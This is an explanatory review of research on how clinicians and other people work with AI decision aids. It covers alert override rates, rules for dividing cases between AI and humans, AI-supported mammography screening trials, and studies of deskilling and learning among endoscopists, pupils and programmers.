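Hospitals had this problem long before language models. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two Saudi hospitals produced 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medications, and clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinicians at another hospital overrode 92% of warnings about drug interactions.

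*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop considering warnings after too many useless ones, so that clinicians habitually dismiss true warnings along with false ones. But a high override rate does not prove fatigue, because many alerts deserve to be overridden. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the doctors who dismissed drug interaction alerts most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as severe drops in blood pressure.

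An aid that catches fewer errors can prevent more of them if doctors take its alerts more seriously. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. One system flags 9 of these and 291 harmless ones, so only 3% of its alerts are right, and doctors act on 3 of the 9. A stricter system flags 7 dangerous prescriptions and 28 harmless ones. If doctors act on 6 of the 7, it prevents twice as many errors.

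Penda faced this trade-off when setting its red alerts. Early versions raised too many alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold. At the start of the 2025 study, AI Consult's first check of at least one part of the record still came back red in 45% of visits. By the end, the rate had fallen to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not. The clinicians who saw alerts may have been making fewer mistakes, or they may have learned what to write to avoid them.

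The colours reduce interruptions, but a green check mark can give false reassurance. Korom and colleagues report that doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, and in 21% of those where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. Green means only that an error is less likely, so a clinician who reads it as approval makes the same mistake as a radiologist who assumes that an unmarked part of a mammogram is healthy.

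### What timing can and cannot fix

Having people commit to a view before they see the AI's can keep their first judgment free of its influence, but it doesn't determine what they do after seeing it. The radiologists kept nearly all their answers and the online participants gave up many good ones, so a hospital cannot assume that committing first will make its staff more accurate. It can find out by collecting first judgments on a random sample of cases, perhaps one in twenty, and checking whether the revisions were improvements. A sample provides most of the information with much less work than collecting first judgments on every case.

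When a doctor and an AI disagree, finding out which is right usually takes another look, another test or another person, regardless of who answered first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists who reject a confident AI on a critical finding could write down their reasons or ask a second radiologist. They compare this with a child welfare hotline where staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call that an algorithm rates as high-risk. Such rules focus the extra effort on disagreements, but they could also push people to accept the AI's answer to avoid the paperwork.

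No arrangement of this kind helps when the person and the AI miss the same thing, because there is no disagreement and no alert. Penda's safety reports during the 2025 study included three such cases. In one, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy to a woman in her first trimester, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer one.

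## Which cases should go to the AI, which to the person, and which to both?

In most designs tested so far, a person decides every case. A hospital or newsroom can instead let the AI decide some cases alone and have people decide the rest, with or without the AI's advice. To divide the cases well, the organization has to know how accurate the AI and the staff are on different kinds of cases.

### A rule for dividing the cases

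Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, propose a rule for yes-or-no decisions. Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is yes. If the AI decides alone, it answers yes when *x* is above 50% and no when it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of cases that people get right when they see that probability. The rule is to automate a case when

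max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

and otherwise to leave it to a person.

Suppose a team has to check 200 statements. The AI gives half of them a 95% chance of being true and the other half a 60% chance. The figures for people in this table are made up.

| AI's probability | AI alone | People who see the probability | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 of 100 right | 88 of 100 right | AI |
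| 60% | 60 of 100 right | 65 of 100 right | Person |

The AI would get 155 of the 200 statements right if it decided them all, and people with its help would get 153. Dividing the statements by the rule would get 160 right.

If people combined the AI's probability perfectly with their own knowledge, *V*(*x*) would never fall below the AI's accuracy, because they could copy its answer whenever they had nothing to add. The rule would then never automate a case. So it automates only cases where people lose accuracy by overruling the AI too often.

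A designer doesn't need to know why people overrule the AI, because overconfidence, distrust and lack of effort all lower *V*(*x*). Researchers can estimate *V*(*x*) from ordinary records of people working with the AI. But the method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, people who see "70%" must do equally well whether the AI's estimate was 70% or the figure averages cases at 50% and 90%.

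For a rare disease, the rule needs a measure of success other than accuracy. If an AI estimates that a woman has a 3% chance of breast cancer, clearing her automatically would be right 97% of the time, but it could still be a bad decision. Suppose a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms. The expected harm of clearing her is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 false alarms, compared with 0.97 for calling her back. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method also works with goals other than accuracy, as long as researchers can measure the outcome.

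### Five ways to check facts

The researchers tested the rule on statements based on Wikipedia, and about two-thirds of the statements were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied the probabilities. Each of 1,501 online participants judged 30 statements in July 2024. They saw the AI's probability, could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and learned the right answer after each statement.

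Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but their accuracy differed widely depending on the AI's probability. Participants did worse than the AI when that probability was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. At a probability of 50%, where the AI could do no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time.

In September 2024, about 2,000 new participants judged statements under five policies, two of which automated the cases where the AI was confident.

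| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No individual probabilities | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | No individual probabilities | 68.9% |

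The third and fourth policies are ordinary decision aids. They made people more accurate, but still slightly less accurate than the AI alone (73.3%), as is usual in the meta-analyses. Dividing the cases produced synergy, but beat the AI alone by only 1.6 percentage points.

The July data predicted the accuracy of every policy to within 1.6 points. The largest error was for people without AI help, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI is confident about also tend to be easier for people.

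### Why the AI's view added so little

After the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Dividing the statements into three bands makes the reason clearer.

| AI's probability | People without AI | People who see the band's average | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% (average 24%) | 61% | 73% | 76% |
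| 40% to 68% (average 57%) | 64% | about 64% | about 60%* |
| Above 68% (average 81%) | 74% | 78% | 81% |

*Calculated from the other published figures.

In the middle band, the AI's probabilities contain little information, so people do about as well without them. The AI's advice helps people most in the outer bands, but there the AI alone does better than people with its advice, so people don't need to judge those statements.

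Hiding the probabilities also saved time. People spent an average of 16 seconds per statement when they did not see the probabilities and 20 seconds when they did, with automated statements counted as zero seconds. Part of this difference arises because the best policy without probabilities automates slightly more statements. When people judged every statement with the AI's help, they spent an average of 45 seconds on each.

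The three-level policy showed people only the average for each band (24%, 57% or 81%). It worked about as well as showing exact probabilities because the graph of *V*(*x*) is close to three straight lines, one for each band. Suppose people are right 75% of the time when they see a probability of 76%, and 83% of the time when they see 86%. If *V*(*x*) is a straight line between those points, people who see 81% for both kinds of statement will be right 79% of the time, which is the average of 75% and 83%. Exact figures would help only if the line curved within a band.

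The researchers call this policy "Stoplight", but participants saw numbers. Red, yellow and green signals like those in the Nairobi clinics might have a different effect.

Participants' main problem was overconfidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the excess weight people gave to their own judgment would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave to the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, weighted their own readings about right but gave too little weight to the AI. The same rule for dividing cases applies to both groups, but they need different training.

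### A forecast for a stronger model

*V*(*x*) describes people, so researchers can combine it with a new model's probabilities to predict how people and that model would work together. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
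| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, dividing the cases between people and the AI raises accuracy by more than 2 points over the AI alone. With Sol, it adds less than half a point, even though people still decide about one statement in seven. Most of these statements are near the edge of the range where people outperform the AI, so it hardly matters who decides them. Having people decide everything would lower accuracy by more than 3 points.

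No one has tested this forecast on people using Sol. People might trust a stronger model more, and the statements that remain difficult for Sol could also be harder for people. Sol may be more accurate than the table suggests, because when the researchers examined 20 statements on which it disagreed with the official answer, they judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Learning to defer

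A rule that uses only the AI's probability can send people cases they are bad at. The *learning to defer* method trains a system to decide who should handle each case, using past cases that include both the right answer and the person's answer. Agarwal and colleagues cite Raghu and colleagues (2019) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples of this approach.

With *A* for the AI's answer, *H* for the person's and *X* for the truth, the usual objective is to minimise

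Pr(*A* ≠ *X* and the AI keeps the case) + Pr(*H* ≠ *X* and the person gets the case)

Because training covers both the AI's answers and the choice of who decides each case, the AI can specialise. If radiologists reliably spot fractures but often miss faint nodules, the system can send them the fractures and specialise in nodules. Designers can also add a penalty for each case that goes to a person.

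The objective treats the person's accuracy as fixed, but accuracy can change with the information the person sees. In the fact-checking experiment, people without AI judged 61% of the statements in the lowest band correctly, while people who saw the AI's signal judged 73% correctly. A designer who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the second group's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

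CoDoC, an earlier medical example that Google researchers introduced in 2023, uses an existing diagnostic AI's confidence scores to decide whether to accept its answer or defer to a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* describes a related system for judging scarring of the liver. Its model was better at recognising early scarring, while radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Dividing the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

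Whether the AI or the person gets a case first can matter. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses of acute respiratory distress syndrome* compares several ways for physicians and AI to work together to diagnose a severe lung condition from chest X-rays.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI first, physician if the AI is uncertain | 86.9% |
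| AI alone | 84.7% |
| Physician first, AI if the physician is uncertain | 82.4% |
| Physician alone | 80.8% |

The AI could decide up to 79% of the cases in the best arrangement. Its uncertainty may have been a better guide to who should decide a case than the physicians' own, but the confidence intervals for the top three arrangements overlap, so their ranking is tentative.

### MASAI: dividing radiologists' attention

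The MASAI mammography trial used AI to decide how many people should read each image. The analysis included 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the usual group, out of 105,934 in the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the main screening results.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
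|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

In the AI group, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% CI 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. Only 7.2% of examinations in that group had the top score of 10 and therefore went to two readers.

Radiologists could see the AI's score from the start, but its marks stayed hidden until the radiologists had finished reading the images and turned the marks on. The researchers intended the score to influence the radiologists, so that knowing a woman's risk would help them raise fewer false alarms about low-risk women and miss fewer cancers in high-risk women.

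The radiologists still rejected many of the AI's warnings. They were told to call back every woman whose examination was in the riskiest 1% or so, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. This helped keep the number of false alarms almost unchanged.

Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never have. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small.

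Interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, provide a better test. Lund University reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues also report that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These comparisons are only descriptive, but they suggest a benefit from AI.

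Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Earlier treatment may still help some of these women, but the trial has not yet shown how many.

### PRAIM and its safety net

A large German study called PRAIM tested a different way of directing radiologists' attention. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and at least one of them used the AI for 260,739 women. The software, made by the company Vara, had two features:

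- A *normal tag* appeared in the list of examinations when the AI found nothing suspicious. It covered 59% of examinations in the AI group.
- A *safety net* covered the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists read these examinations without further help from the AI. If they found nothing suspicious, an alert showed them where to look and asked them to reconsider.

The safety net is a form of human-first reading in which the AI interrupts only when it strongly disagrees with the radiologist. It displayed an alert in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 (48%) of them. These changes led them to call back 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer. The veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's opinion on every finding almost never changed their answers, so people may take alerts more seriously when they appear only for a few strong disagreements.

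After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% CI 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back was slightly lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the more suspicious ones. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and adjusted their analysis for it. Their checks support the adjustment, but it can't protect against bias as well as random assignment does. Vara also took part in the research.

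PRAIM also suggests what might happen if the AI cleared women without a human reading. Radiologists called back 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. They called back about 95 women for each cancer found in this group, compared with fewer than three for each cancer found through the safety net. In a simulation where nobody read the examinations tagged normal, the reading workload fell by 57%, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate was 15% lower.

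### What happens when nobody reads the low-risk images?

A Spanish study published in March 2026 let AI clear some women on its own. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. According to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the recall rate rose by 14.8% (95% CI 9.0% to 20.6%), above the limit the researchers had set.

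This is almost exactly the opposite of the 15% fall in the German simulation. The two programmes used different procedures, so many things could explain the difference. One possibility is that radiologists call back more women when they know the AI has already removed the low-risk ones. A simulation based on old decisions would miss this because it assumes radiologists will read the remaining images as they did before.

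That also calls for caution about a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, which Yao and Chae (2026) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. The study estimates that using AI to select examinations for human reading could cut readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

### The case for separate roles

Eric Topol, a cardiologist, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, argued in a July 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should have separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models:

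- *AI first:* the AI prepares material, such as a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- *Doctor first:* the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- *Case allocation:* the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they work together on the rest.

They argue that radiologists often can't tell when to trust the AI, so they follow some bad advice and reject some good advice. If the AI and the radiologist handle separate work, radiologists make fewer of these choices. A hospital could also switch between models as needed. In one of their examples, a trauma centre uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching.

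Case allocation has the best support because it resembles the policies that worked in the fact-checking experiment. Rajpurkar called it the most promising of the three in Radiology Today. He later proposed a more specific version, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

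The other two models may only move the problem to a different step, because people still have to decide how far to trust the AI. If an AI summarises a patient's records and leaves out an earlier cancer, a radiologist who doesn't notice the omission will interpret the scan without a crucial fact. If it drafts a report, someone has to check the draft.

Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor' between AI, radiologists* reports that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, so he may profit if hospitals adopt such systems. But he and Topol recommend testing the models in pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes.

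### Mistakes that nobody sees

When an AI decides a case alone, no one can catch its mistake. When it has a calibrated 95% probability of being right, it will still be wrong in about one case in 20. A person who reviewed all of these cases might introduce more mistakes than they fixed, as in the fact-checking experiment, but without that review, the AI may miss a cancer that a radiologist would have seen.

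The 20 cancers in PRAIM's normal-tagged examinations are a minimum estimate of what the AI missed, because they include only those that radiologists found. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed would appear later. Better software may not catch these. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an update gave top scores to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but not to more of the interval cancers (44.5% with the new version, 45.0% with the old).

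Rereading a small random sample of the cleared cases is not enough to detect such rare mistakes. At the rate in PRAIM, radiologists would find one cancer in about 7,700 examinations with a normal tag. If they reread 1% of the 154,891 tagged examinations, they would expect to find 0.2 cancers, and only two even if the AI missed ten times as many. A screening programme therefore also needs to track interval cancers, which can take two years to appear.

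The AI's scores can also change meaning when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites, the distribution of cases was different and the AI needed new thresholds. The AI did not affect patient care in that test. If it had cleared cases automatically, an outdated threshold could have sent home women who needed further tests.

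### A different mix of cases for people

Automating some cases changes the mix left for people to review. In PRAIM's AI group, screening found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women. Without the examinations tagged as normal, the figure would have been 15.7. Radiologists would see cancer more than twice as often, which might keep them alert, but they would also see far fewer ordinary images. Trainees in particular might lose the practice those images provide.

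The remaining work may also be more tiring. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those without a confident AI prediction, and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Cutting the number of readings by 57% would therefore save less than 57% of the time, and if employers filled the saved time with more examinations, radiologists would spend their days on mostly difficult cases.

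People's use of the AI can change too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned to use the AI better or become less critical of it. Either way, a *V*(*x*) measured in the first month could be wrong a year later, so a hospital has to keep measuring it.

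### Does dividing the work strengthen judgment?

In the fact-checking experiment, dividing the cases between people and the AI improved the overall results but not people's judgment. The gain came from taking away decisions that people made badly. The AI's probabilities hardly helped them on the statements they still judged.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants would have gained 2.2 points by weighing the AI's probabilities and their own information perfectly. That is close to the 2.6 points gained by automating the cases where the AI was confident, compared with letting people decide every case with the same probabilities. Automation is easier, because nobody knows how to teach people to weigh evidence perfectly. But an organisation that wants people to stay able to decide every case has a reason to try training first, especially when the possible loss of accuracy is this small.

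PRAIM's normal tag encourages radiologists to spend less time on an examination, and could eventually replace their reading. Its safety net prompts them to look again after they have formed their own opinion, and the 204 cancers found this way could account for most of the estimated gain in detection. A hospital with enough radiologists could therefore use the safety net alone and otherwise have them read examinations as before. It would probably still find most of the extra cancers, though it would lose most of the time savings.

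## Do people lose skill when they work with AI, and can design prevent it?

When an AI clears the low-risk mammograms, radiologists no longer practise on them. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, distinguish three ways in which working with AI can damage a doctor's skill:

- *Deskilling* is losing a skill that one used to have.
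- *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire an essential skill in the first place.
- *Mis-skilling* is learning wrong habits from the AI's errors or biases.

Researchers can detect any of these only by testing people without AI after they have worked or trained with it. Most experiments on decision aids don't include this test.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the large bowel and removes any adenomas they find, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer, so hospitals use the rate as a measure of quality. But the rate also depends on the patients, because older people and men have more adenomas.

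Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen and switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The study compared roughly three months before the centres introduced the AI with three months after.

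| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In unaided colonoscopies, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.89). Scimex quotes a commentary that calls the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

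### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

The study had no comparison centre without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

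The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The statistical adjustment could only partly correct for this, because it split patients into just two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. However, the second group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate.

Busier doctors may also have hurried, and a doctor who rushes can miss adenomas without having lost any skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

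The results with AI are another reason to suspect that the patients or working conditions changed. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials that found detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. If nothing else had changed in Poland, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials overstate the benefit of AI because using it makes doctors worse in the unaided comparison group. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in those groups had used AI.

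The fall was also uneven. Five of the doctors were women, and their unaided detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. They did about a quarter of the unaided colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. The men's rate fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. With so few doctors, a change in the patients or habits of a few of them could produce most of the result. The centre with the highest rate before AI also had the largest fall, as often happens when a group starts unusually high by luck. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, as often after AI arrived as before.

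Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over decades. Bainbridge's operators lost their skills through disuse, but these doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when they had AI. If the doctors were only paying less attention, the fall should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

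In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may practise spotting less and put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. But better exposure should help doctors find more adenomas, and in the study they found fewer.

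In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, raised the opposite concern, that the study may have understated the harm because its detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed this was possible and said their study was meant to generate hypotheses that trials should now test.

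### Two studies that found no decline

A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed its doctors for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it. They tracked adenoma detection using a running total that shows whether doctors are improving or getting worse. In unaided colonoscopies, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others did not change significantly.

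This is reassuring about long-term use, but the doctors might have improved anyway with three years of practice, which could have hidden some harm from AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, adds that the study covered one centre and included no beginners, and that developers of the AI were on the research team.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, more seriously ill patients may have gone to the rooms without AI, despite the matching.

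In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) gave doctors AI and later took it away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports on 13 doctors who did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, always in the same order. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not a laboratory confirmed it was an adenoma.

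| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But for experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial therefore makes a large lasting loss unlikely but does not rule out one nearly as big as the Polish study found. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

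Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI from day to day, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital should worry less about permanent loss of skill than about how its doctors perform on days when the software is off.

None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months. Sánchez looked for direct evidence of deskilling across clinical medicine and found only the Polish study. Deskilling among radiologists and pathologists is still largely inferred from colonoscopy and from experiments that measured people while they were using AI.

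### Pupils with two kinds of tutor

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to use it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without help. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

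The researchers assigned each class to one of three practice conditions. The first group had only books and notes. The second could also use a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had a guarded version of the chatbot, with hidden instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Those instructions also included the correct solution and common mistakes.

| Average score | Books and notes | Plain chatbot | Guarded tutor |
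|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Unaided exam | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores unchanged, so it prevented the harm but did not help pupils learn more. Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A school that relied on practice scores or pupils' opinions would have judged both tools a success.

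The experiment also helps distinguish never-skilling from mis-skilling. When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors badly hurt pupils' practice scores, which suggests that many pupils copied wrong answers without noticing. Yet its reasoning errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on pupils' scores on the matching exam problem, though there was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors had one. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message to it was a request for the answer.

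That does not rule out mis-skilling elsewhere. These pupils saw each error once, whereas a trainee radiologist might see the same model repeat a mistake for years. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed errors in a language model's answers. People who miss an error may learn it, but a study would have to test them later without the model to show this.

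### Programmers learning a new library

Adults with professional experience can have the same problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is a study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half the participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

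Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably gave them useful practice.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

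| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

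People who asked for explanations scored much higher and spent only a few more minutes. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The groups were also very small.

The setting probably discouraged learning. Participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, and they had no reason to expect to use Trio again. Still, many people learn new tools at work under similar pressure. The quiz followed immediately, so it does not show how much either group would remember a month later.

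### When AI helps people learn

AI does not always reduce learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, some only after 10 minutes of reading, and some not at all. On a test without the book or the tutor, students with full access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without AI.

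Students who had to read before using the tutor scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those with full access, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.066). The researchers had predicted the opposite. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, while the others used it gradually as they read.

The result probably differs from that of the maths experiment because the AI could do less of the work for the student. When a chatbot solves a practice problem, the student misses the practice, but these students still had to understand a paragraph after the tutor explained it. They also could not ask the tutor for the test answers because they had not seen the questions.

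Endoscopists who trained with AI also did better in a small study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Over each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies, the AI-trained group had a detection rate of 35.5%, and the other group had a rate of 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts in training had taught them to look carefully.

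The narrow confidence interval for this difference (2.9 to 7.6 points) is misleading. The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned. Detection rates vary so much between doctors that one or two talented trainees could account for the gap.

### Which countermeasures have researchers tested?

The table lists the main proposals for preserving skill, with the evidence on how people later perform without AI.

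| Measure | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hints before answers | Tested with pupils | Prevented the loss, no gain |
| A delay before AI access | Tested with students | No benefit, possibly worse |
| Practice problems matched to the learner | Tested with students | Exam scores up 0.15 standard deviations |
| Regular unaided sessions | Recommended | |
| Feedback on outcomes | Recommended | |
| Simulation | Recommended | |

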